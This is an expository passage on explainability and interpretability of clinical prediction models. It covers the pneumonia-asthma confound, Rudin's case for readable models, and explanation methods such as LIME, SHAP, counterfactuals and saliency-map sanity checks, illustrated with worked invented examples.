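XPLAIN started with two bodies of knowledge, medical facts and general methods. The facts included that low potassium and high calcium affect the heart in the same way. One method, for any drug that can be toxic, was to look for findings that make its dangerous effects worse and to lower the dose if the patient has one. XPLAIN searched the facts for such findings, identified low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each into a new program. When a user asked why that program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could print the chain of causes and then the reason for a smaller dose.

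This is a real justification, but it is only as good as the medical facts people supplied. It also supports the direction of a change better than the size, because the developer had to provide any numerical weights XPLAIN needed.

The missing reasons are harder to supply for a trained model than for either program, because its weights have no author to ask. The only reason for a weight may be a pattern in the records.

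### The asthma rule

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s that shows how misleading such a pattern can be. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

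The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general, which is the opposite of what a doctor would expect. This was because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective.

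Invented figures show why acting on the rule would be dangerous. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that 20% of those with asthma would die if they stayed at home, but only 5% die after intensive care. Nearly all the asthma patients receive intensive care, so their recorded death rate is about 5%, and a model trained on the records will rate them as low-risk. If the hospital then treats them as outpatients, it takes away the care that made their risk low, and their death rate rises towards 20%. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because those with asthma had also received intensive care.

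The rule's computation was easy to follow, and so was the contrast with the same patient without asthma, whose predicted risk would have been higher. The records also justified the rule, but only as a forecast for patients who would receive the usual care. The project wanted to use the predictions to decide who would receive that care.

The readable rules exposed the asthma pattern, although Padmanabhan and colleagues describe it as the error of a black-box model. The researchers who found it concluded that the neural networks must have learned it too. They knew how to correct the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate pregnancy as a sign of low risk.

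The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. The regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct its weight on asthma by hand.

About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets. The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would need to investigate further to be sure. A readable model can reveal a strange pattern, but finding its cause requires someone who knows how hospitals treat patients.

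### Kidney injury and dopamine

The philosopher Juan Durán, whom Pierce and colleagues quote, distinguishes scientific explanations from classifications and predictions. A classification organises what people know, while a scientific explanation helps them understand why something is the case. He argues that much of what is called explainable AI only classifies and predicts.

By this standard, "half of patients like this one go to intensive care" is a classification. Even if accurate, it would probably not satisfy a relative who asked why the patient was getting worse. Miller similarly finds that statistical generalisations don't satisfy people as explanations of events unless a causal explanation comes with them. The formula's full calculation explains why the output was 50%, but it doesn't explain the illness.

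Pierce and colleagues apply Durán's distinction to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that has many competing definitions. It often accompanies sepsis, and patients who have it are more likely to die. Pierce and colleagues imagine a "golden bullet", a drug that completely prevents kidney injury in patients with sepsis, and point out that nobody could predict how many lives it would save without knowing what causes the deaths.

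Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of sepsis patients with kidney injury die, compared with 20% of those without it. If kidney injury causes all the extra deaths, the drug would cut the death rate in the first group to 20%. If kidney injury is only a sign of more severe sepsis, which kills by other routes, the drug would save nobody. A model trained on these records would make the same predictions in both cases, and a correct explanation of the model would also be the same.

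More data may not solve this problem. Pierce and colleagues discuss the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch's argument that large datasets can reveal causes if they include every relevant factor and all potentially relevant combinations of factors, and if background conditions stay stable. They accept this in theory, but object that in clinical practice nobody can be certain that a dataset meets these conditions. Researchers already need some theory of the disease to know which factors to include.

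A causal theory can also mislead. Doctors used to give patients dopamine to prevent kidney injury because it increases urine output. According to Pierce and colleagues, randomised trials then linked dopamine to more kidney injury and more deaths, and doctors abandoned the practice. The effect on urine output was real, but it did not mean the drug would protect the kidneys or the patient. A randomised trial can show whether a treatment helps even when nobody understands why, so finding out what would help a patient can require different evidence from finding out what is making them worse.

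### Conclusions about treatment

Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It gave one patient a 93% risk. The six inputs that raised this prediction most were all drugs from the patient's last hospital stay, including several for cancer chemotherapy. Together they added about 1.5 to the log-odds, as much as high lactate does in the invented formula.

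This list accurately explains the prediction, because the model adds up such contributions. Still, no doctor would conclude that the patient would have been safer without the drugs. Caruana and colleagues read the list as a sign that the cancer might not be responding to treatment. They stress that the model had learned only an association and that human experts had to infer the cause.

The mistake is easier to make with a laboratory value. In the pneumonia data, BUN, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage, was recorded as 0 if nobody had measured it or if staff had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital recorded lactate the same way, "normal lactate" would include patients whose doctors had seen no reason to test them. The gap between 18% and 50% would then partly reflect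 what doctors had already noticed at the bedside, and a doctor could lower a patient's predicted risk by not ordering the test.

Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret readable models causally, and that the effect a model assigns to one input can change when developers add or remove another. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the same warning about feature attribution for black-box models. An input with a high score may be a proxy for something unmeasured.

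So even a perfect account of a model doesn't show which treatment would work, but it can help a doctor decide what to do next. If she knows that the 50% depends heavily on lactate, she can repeat the test and look for whatever is raising the lactate.

Some decisions require only a reliable prediction. A hospital can keep an intensive care bed free for a patient with a 50% risk of transfer without knowing what is wrong. Watching that patient more closely is also fairly safe. Reducing care because of a low predicted risk is much riskier, since the risk may be low only because of the care, as it was for the patients with asthma.

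The alert at Stanford Hospital is safer in this respect because it prompts staff to look for causes, and the staff decide on the treatment.

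## Interpretability: models that a person can read directly

Anyone can look at the three weights in the invented formula for predicting transfer to intensive care, so the formula doesn't need a second program to explain it. Most writers would call it interpretable, though they disagree about whether "interpretable" means anything different from "explainable".

### Competing definitions

Two systems could each give the 80-year-old with fast breathing and high lactate a 50% risk. One is the formula, and the other is the neural network with 10,400 weights plus a second program that prints "With normal lactate, the predicted risk would be 18%."

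Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) report in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* that some writers, including Miller, use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. In this usage, both systems are interpretable and explainable as long as people can understand why they gave 50%. Graziani and colleagues found that more writers distinguish between the words, though they do so in different ways.

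In their 2022 paper, Amann and colleagues treat explainability as the general goal and describe two technical ways to pursue it. The first is to use an interpretable algorithm, whose decision process is inherently and intuitively understandable to the intended user. The second is to use a black box and add a method that tries to explain it afterwards, often by fitting a simpler model that approximates it. The formula is an example of the first, and the network with its printed sentence is an example of the second.

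Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide explainability into interpretability and fidelity. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the model. A model that people can read is its own explanation, so the explanation is automatically faithful. A black-box model is explainable only if the explanation added to it is both interpretable and faithful.

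Markus and colleagues divide interpretability into clarity and parsimony. An explanation is clear if it gives a single rationale, and gives similar rationales for similar cases. It is parsimonious if it is compact. The printed sentence is compact, but it would not be clear if the program gave lactate as the reason for this patient and age for an almost identical one. The sentence could also be both clear and parsimonious but describe the network incorrectly, in which case the system would have an interpretable explanation without being explainable.

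Combi and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which users can intuit the cause of a decision and consistently predict the system's results from their experience with it. They define explainability as the overlap of interpretability with usability, usefulness and understandability, where understandability means whether users can find out how the system works. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) applies these terms to a score that predicts death in intensive care. Interpretability covers which of the patient's characteristics drove the score, and understandability covers how the system combines, say, vital signs with clinical notes. By Combi and colleagues' definition, a nurse who has never used a logarithm might find the network more interpretable than the formula if she has seen hundreds of the network's predictions and can guess its outputs.

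| Usage | The formula | The network with its printed sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms | interpretable and explainable | interpretable and explainable |
| Two routes | interpretable | black box with an added explanation |
| Part and whole | explainable, because people can read it | explainable only if the sentence is clear, compact and true of the network |
| Anticipating outputs | interpretable to users who can predict its results | interpretable to users who can predict its results |

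From here on, interpretability means the extent to which a person can directly understand a model or an explanation of it. This is closest to how Markus and colleagues use the term. Interpretability in this sense can vary by degree and by reader, and we can call the printed sentence readable without calling the network readable. An explanation can also be readable but false. Being able to predict a system's outputs is good evidence of understanding it, but a nurse can learn from repeated use that the network gives breathless patients high numbers and still not know why.

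The term "interpretability" is still commonly used more loosely. For example, *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) rates large neural networks on how interpretable their predictions are to clinicians, though nobody can read such a network's weights directly.

### Reading the formula

Bakumenko and colleagues quote an intensive care clinician who wanted "to know the equation to know what the weights are". In the invented formula, fast breathing has a weight of 1.0, which multiplies the odds of transfer by about 2.7. High lactate has a weight of 1.5, which multiplies them by about 4.5, and age 75 or over has a weight of 0.5, which multiplies them by about 1.6. If the 80-year-old's lactate were normal, the even odds would be divided by 4.5, and the probability of transfer would fall from 50% to about 18%.

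A reader can also see that, for every patient, no sign lowers the risk and high lactate adds 1.5, regardless of age or breathing. A doctor who thinks high lactate is more worrying in someone who is breathing normally can see at once that the formula doesn't give it more weight in that case.

The weights don't show how often the predictions come true, or what would help the patient. Their sizes can also mislead when inputs have different units. If the formula measured age in years, a weight of 0.02 would look small next to 1.5 for lactate, but 40 extra years would add 0.8 to the total.

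A weight also depends on which other inputs the model includes, as Caruana and colleagues warned. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of unvaccinated and 12% of vaccinated older people catch flu, while the figures for younger people are 5% and 3%. In both groups, vaccinated people catch flu less often. But if the groups are the same size, and 80% of older people and only 20% of younger people are vaccinated, then 10.2% of all vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 8% of all unvaccinated people. The weight a model gives to vaccination would therefore be positive if the model left out age and negative if it included age, although a person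 could easily read the weight in either case.

### When simple kinds of model become unreadable

Zachary Lipton distinguishes three properties that people conflate when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and weights and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will converge on a single solution.

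*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these properties as nested, so a simulatable model also has the other two. A small logistic regression with familiar inputs has all three, but other models have only some.

Suppose the hospital moves to a logistic regression with 300 inputs, many of them correlated. Software can list a patient's largest contributions exactly, but no doctor can think about 300 terms together. Rudin puts the human limit at seven items, give or take two. Correlation also makes the individual weights hard to interpret. If the record contains two lactate measurements that nearly always agree, one from an artery and one from a vein, training could produce weights of 0.75 and 0.75, 1.5 and 0, or 2.5 and −1.0. The predictions would be almost identical, but with the last pair, a doctor would read that a high value on one of the lactate measurements makes the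 patient safer. Statisticians understand the training procedure very well, but the model has lost simulatability and its individual weights no longer make much sense.

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. If every path has 20 questions, a doctor can follow one patient's path in a few minutes, which gives her a local explanation, but the whole tree can have more than a million endpoints (2²⁰), too many to read as a global explanation. Zachary Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore need two versions, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. The patient's path also may not show what the tree would have predicted if the patient's lactate had been normal, because that answer may be on another branch with different questions.

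Now suppose the formula goes back to three inputs, but one is a "severity score" that a neural network computes from a chest X-ray. A person can still do the sum but can't say what a score of 0.7 means, so the arithmetic is simulatable but the model isn't decomposable. According to Zachary Lipton, linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the performance of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. In that respect, the deep network can be more decomposable.

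It helps if people can check the network's output. Innani and colleagues count a network as interpretable at the level of its output if it produces a quantity that a pathologist recognises, such as the number of dividing cells. The pathologist can compare that number with the slide, which she can't do with the severity score, and then read a simple formula that uses the number to predict tumour grade.

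Zachary Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy version of any of them. Amann and colleagues report doubts about whether inherently transparent models exist. These are good reasons not to call a whole family of models interpretable, but they don't apply to a particular small model, such as the three-input formula.

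### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She calls a model interpretable if its developers have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the field. For example, they might require that the predicted risk never fall as a certain measurement rises.

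She starts from the need to check and correct models when mistakes can seriously harm people. She argues that people can't rely on an explanation added to a black box for this. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and any other explanation will sometimes be wrong without users knowing when.

Rudin also argues that black boxes are hard to combine with outside information. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. By contrast, a doctor who reads the ward formula can see that it leaves out how ill the patient looks.

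Complicated models also create more chances for error. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% for a model that needs only three items.

These advantages might not be enough if readable models made worse predictions, but Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She makes this claim most strongly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of diagnoses and test results.

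Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read the results, they were able to correct the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more. The most accurate models they found were small and readable. In criminal justice, she cites a list of three rules, using only age, sex and past offences, that had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from a Florida county.

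Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to look for a readable model. A finite dataset often can't distinguish between many different models that are all close to the best accuracy, a collection researchers call the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. Rudin presents this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists for a particular dataset. But readable models with similar performance can show significantly different patterns, as *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out. Two doctors could each correctly read a different accurate model and come away with different reasons for the same patient's risk.

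Rudin concedes that good readable models take more expert time and can be very hard to compute. One of her methods searches for the model with the lowest sum of its error rate and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error on the training data by at least one percentage point. The method therefore gives up some accuracy to keep the model short, and her claim amounts to saying that this loss of accuracy is usually small.

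She therefore suggests a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In 2018 she had not come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. That was one researcher's experience, though a broad one, and many more comparisons are now available.

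### Accuracy on patient records

For ordinary clinical tables, most comparisons support her. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, in which machine learning ranked patients by risk (AUC) no better than logistic regression. Hu and colleagues explain that clinical datasets tend to be noisy and fairly small, with few inputs, and that complex models need more data. In one study, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) could need more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression.

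The 2019 analysis is limited because 56 of its 71 studies didn't report calibration, which is whether predicted risks match the rates at which events actually happen. Its definition of machine learning, which Hu and colleagues adopt, also includes some forms of logistic regression, so the analysis didn't strictly compare readable models with black boxes.

More recent clinical studies vary:

- *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* found virtually identical AUC and calibration for logistic regression and three more complex models. The likely reason is that the log-odds of high blood pressure rise in nearly a straight line with age and body mass index, which leaves flexible models little to add.
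- *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. The mean AUC was 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine learning, but the machine learning results ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. These averages come from different studies, so they are not a direct contest.
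- *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) describes a point score for intensive care that uses 15 variables and performs as well as black boxes.
- *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) found the opposite. XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, predicted falls better than a readable score. The readable score was still a substantial improvement on the tool already in use.

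Neural networks also clearly beat logistic regression in the pneumonia project, so the trade-off does occur on some clinical tables.

On tables from many fields, black boxes now clearly outperform linear models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating based on how often each one beats the others. The leading neural network scored 1569 and the best linear entry 919, so the network should win about 98% of the time. On average, the best method's error was about 31% lower than that linear entry's, so the wins weren't all narrow. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives a later ranking on the same benchmark, with a top score of 1883 and a score of 1033 for the best linear entry.

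The new leaders are tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table without the usual training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters. Its strongest version ranked first among 89 entries on TabArena and beat the best method that wasn't a foundation model on 96% of the data splits. The lead is weaker on tests that resemble a move to a new hospital or a later year, where Prior Labs found that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best, at least when very large tables were included. Those networks are also black boxes, so this result doesn't favor readable models.

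These rankings are strong evidence against using a linear model by default on a large, complex table. They are weaker evidence against Rudin, because linear models are only the plainest kind of readable model. A generalised additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

A doctor can look at each curve on its own, for example to see how predicted risk changes with age. Some terms, like f₃ here, combine two inputs. Caruana and colleagues used this kind of model when they returned to the pneumonia data.

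Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues evaluated models of this type in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2026). In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence against such a trade-off. Their benchmark covers 16 readable methods and 216 datasets. For yes/no predictions, no method was consistently best, so a developer has to try several. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with one another, so their benchmark doesn't show what a hospital would lose by giving up a black box.

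According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models perform worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. If high lactate were dangerous only in older patients who were also breathing fast, separate curves for lactate, age and breathing rate couldn't represent that. Developers could add a term for all three inputs together, but each such term makes the model harder to read.

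A hospital that uses a few dozen familiar measurements can therefore reasonably hope that a readable model will do about as well as a black box, but it should test this on its own patients. Rudin's weaker proposal would be a sensible rule because it would require the supplier to show what the black box adds.

### Images and text

Hu and colleagues accept that machine learning is clearly superior for medical images and text. Readability is also harder to define for such data. One pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a short list of weighted pixels would explain very little. Rudin agrees that this kind of simplicity makes no sense for images.

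Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of an image with examples. During training, such a network selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph of a bird, it measures how closely parts of the image resemble its prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. The prediction is calculated from these similarities, so they explain it directly and no separate explanation has to be produced afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from.

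But only the last step is readable. The layers underneath still determine what counts as similar, and they might match two patches because of the lighting. The formula with the severity score has much the same problem, except that here a radiologist could at least look at the two patches and disagree with the match.

*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends prototypes, among other designs, but acknowledges that simple scores doctors can calculate by hand may not be accurate enough for complex data. Zachary Lipton warns that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term aim of improving care. If a black box finds tumours that the best readable model misses, a hospital that chooses the readable model accepts missing them. If it wants both the black box and reasons for its results,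 it must rely on an added explanation.

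## Fidelity: whether an added explanation describes the model

If a hospital keeps a black-box model and adds an explanation to it, someone has to check that the explanation matches the model. Markus and colleagues call this property fidelity and divide it into completeness and soundness. An explanation is complete if it gives enough information to compute the model's output for a given input, and sound if it is correct about the model.

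An explanation can be sound without being complete. "Lactate contributed most to this prediction" may be true, but nobody can compute a risk of 50% from it. A small decision tree that imitates a neural network is complete, because a person can use it to compute a risk for any patient, but it is unsound wherever it disagrees with the network. Developers can count how often the two give the same prediction, but the tree may still reach that prediction in a different way from the network.

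Markus and colleagues conclude that feature attributions are not complete, because they give only a partial account of the model.

### Plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a human expert would expect. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at FDA, 2025) distinguishes plausibility from fidelity. In its example, a flawed classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by using patient information in the background of the image, much as the pathology model relied on slide edges. A heat map that highlights the background is implausible but describes the classifier accurately.

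Lago and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method for consistency (whether similar images get similar explanations), then for plausibility, then for fidelity. Only methods that pass all three would go on to tests with clinicians. It seems safer to test fidelity before plausibility, because the accurate heat map of the flawed classifier would fail the plausibility test, and a developer who stopped there might blame the heat map and miss the fault in the classifier.

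### Two models to explain

The following invented example shows what the main methods can and can't recover. Two black boxes predict the risk of transfer to intensive care from two signs:

| Patient's signs | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither sign | 10% | 10% |
| fast breathing only | 20% | 35% |
| high lactate only | 30% | 45% |
| both | 70% | 70% |

In Model B, fast breathing always adds 25 percentage points to the predicted risk, and high lactate adds 35. In Model A, each sign adds much less by itself, but together they raise the risk sharply. Both models predict a 70% risk for a patient with both signs, and the doctor wants to know why.

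### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple formula to the black box's behaviour around one case. It works in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that a person can recognise and that software can switch off, such as signs, words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off parts at random.
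3. Run the black box on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula with only a few terms to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the closest copies count most.

In symbols, the last step chooses the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is a copy, f(z) is the black box's output for it, g(z) is the formula's output and π(z) is the weight.

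Suppose LIME gives the unchanged patient a weight of 1, copies with one sign switched off a weight of ½, and the copy with both switched off a weight of ¼. It then recovers Model B exactly: 10 + 25 for fast breathing + 35 for high lactate. For Model A it gives roughly −3 + 30 for fast breathing + 40 for high lactate. This formula puts the patient's risk at 67% instead of Model A's 70%. Without high lactate it gives 27% instead of 20%, and with neither sign it gives an impossible −3%.

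Ribeiro and colleagues aim for local fidelity, which means that the formula should match the black box near the case, and they don't claim that it holds farther away. They point out that software can measure the mismatch on the altered copies and show it to the user. A doctor who saw a large mismatch would know not to rely on the formula.

LIME can't explain some behaviour, however good the fit. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching off patches of the image won't reveal the reason, because the tone covers the whole picture. Real cases also have too many possible altered copies to test, so LIME uses a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to the resulting noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook.

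LIME is best suited to a doctor who wants to know which inputs matter most to the model for patients very like this one.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the gap between a patient's prediction and a baseline, such as the prediction for a patient with neither sign. They come from game theory, where they are used to share a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned them into SHAP, a general method for explaining predictions, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

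Because an input's contribution can depend on the order in which inputs are added, Shapley values average over every possible order. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the model's output when input i joins the set. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

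Two signs can be added in only two orders, and each sign's score is the average of what it adds in each order. In Model A, fast breathing raises the risk from 10% to 20% if it comes first and from 30% to 70% if it comes second, an average increase of 25 points. High lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, an average of 35. In Model B the order makes no difference, and the scores are again 25 and 35.

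So both models produce the same explanation for this patient. A doctor who wants to know what the risk would be without high lactate will probably subtract 35 from 70 and get 35%. This is right for Model B, but Model A would give 20%. The scores are the correct averages for both models, but they don't let a person reconstruct what would have changed the prediction.

Confusingly, many computer scientists call an attribution method "complete" if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which is a much weaker condition than the one Markus and colleagues set. The scores for both models meet the weaker condition, since 25 + 35 = 70 − 10.

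The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline were a patient with only fast breathing, Model A's prediction would rise from 20% to 70%, and all 50 points would go to lactate. The score for breathing would drop from 25 points to zero, although neither the patient nor the model had changed. SHAP's baseline is normally an average over a reference group, so the same patient could get different scores in a hospital whose patients are generally sicker.

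The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so for larger models the software uses only a sample of them. It must also estimate what the model would predict if some inputs were unknown. It usually replaces those inputs with values from other patients, as if the inputs were independent. This can create impossible patients, such as a pregnant 80-year-old, and the scores then partly reflect the model's predictions for them.

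Shapley values remain popular partly because Lundberg and Lee showed that they are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: they sum to the right total, they give nothing to absent inputs, and an input's score never falls if the model changes in a way that keeps or increases that input's contribution. Padmanabhan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that SHAP is often considered the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. They give the example of a patient with a 15% risk in a population where the average is 10%. Age might account for +2 percentage points, blood pressure for +4 and current medication for −1. From these scores, a doctor can see how the five extra points are divided among the inputs, but not what the model would predict if the blood pressure were normal.

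### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation does give that kind of answer. Someone chooses a target, such as a risk below 25%. Software then varies the patient's inputs, reruns the black box on each version, and keeps the smallest change that reaches the target.

For the patient with both signs, the search gives different results for the two models. In Model A, normal lactate is enough, because it lowers the risk to 20%. In Model B, normal lactate leaves the risk at 35% and normal breathing leaves it at 45%, so both signs would have to change.

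Markus and colleagues note that developers can find counterfactual explanations by trial and error, and describe a more sophisticated method from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. When this method was applied to a model of diabetes risk, it produced, for example, the statement that a person's score would be 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3. They suggest that clinicians and patients would find this form familiar because doctors already talk this way.

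The statement is sound if the software has rerun the model, but it is far from complete because it covers only one of many alternatives. Several equally small changes may reach the target, and the software's choice among them determines which input the doctor hears about.

### Heat maps

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map (also called a saliency map) that colours the parts of the picture that most affect the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for, say, pneumonia would change if a pixel's value changed very slightly. Pixels with a larger effect get a stronger colour.

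Other methods adjust this calculation. Grad-CAM applies it to the network's last convolutional layer, which retains only approximate locations in the image, so its map is coarser. Guided Backpropagation replaces negative values with zero as it works back from the score to the pixels. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, often a black image, and adds up the gradients as the real image gradually replaces it.

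A researcher can also cover part of the image, rerun the network and see whether the score falls. This is more direct, but Innani and colleagues warn that a patch of solid colour on a tissue slide looks like nothing in real tissue, so the network's reaction to the patch can distort the result.

A heat map shows where in the image the score comes from, but not what the network detected there. A bright area over one lung could mean the network detected fluid, a shadow or a chest tube.

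### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) worried that researchers were choosing heat maps by how convincing they looked. They reasoned that a heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when someone erases that learning.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested heat maps in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the heat map after each step. The second trained a new network on images whose labels had been shuffled, then compared its heat maps with those of a properly trained network. The new network memorised the shuffled labels of more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The tests used ordinary photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes.

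Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random.

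The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Someone who saw the outline of a bird or a tumour could easily mistake it for evidence of what the network was using.

Passing the test proves little. A program that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would pass, since new weights would give new speckles. Failing may also be less decisive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation both passed on images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label. An ordinary photograph of a bird may contain little else to highlight, so a map may highlight the bird whether or not the network has learned anything.

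Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image model, and the maps changed a lot, as they should. Lago and colleagues included a version of it when they compared two heat-map methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion in a known position. Ablation-CAM, which removes parts of the network and measures the effect, did better on both plausibility and fidelity than Eigen-CAM, which displays the network's main patterns of activity. But the heat maps shifted when the researchers changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. This was a small demonstration with one network, and real mammograms vary in many more ways.

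Lago and colleagues also describe deletion tests, in which removing the input with the highest score should change the output more than removing any other. The Shapley values for Model A pass this test, because removing high lactate lowers the risk by 50 points and removing fast breathing lowers it by 40. The values for Model B also pass, with drops of 35 and 25. The test confirms that lactate has the largest effect in both models, but it doesn't detect that a score of 35 understates lactate's effect in Model A.

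### Chest X-rays and radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with human markings for ten findings, such as a collapsed lung or an implanted device. The study converted each heat map into a marked area and measured how well it located the finding, using human experts' performance as a benchmark.

All seven methods did significantly worse than the experts. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but it fell furthest behind the experts on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. It did better when the network was more confident. Some clinics were already using heat maps to check the quality of AI readings of chest X-rays, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

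The comparison is mainly a test of plausibility. If a heat map misses a collapsed lung, the method may have described the network badly, or the network may have based its prediction on something else. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, the map fails a radiologist who wants to use it to find the abnormality. But the difference matters to a developer, because the network needs fixing only in the second case.

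### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly looked at the top five to ten inputs, and counted two methods as disagreeing if they listed different inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

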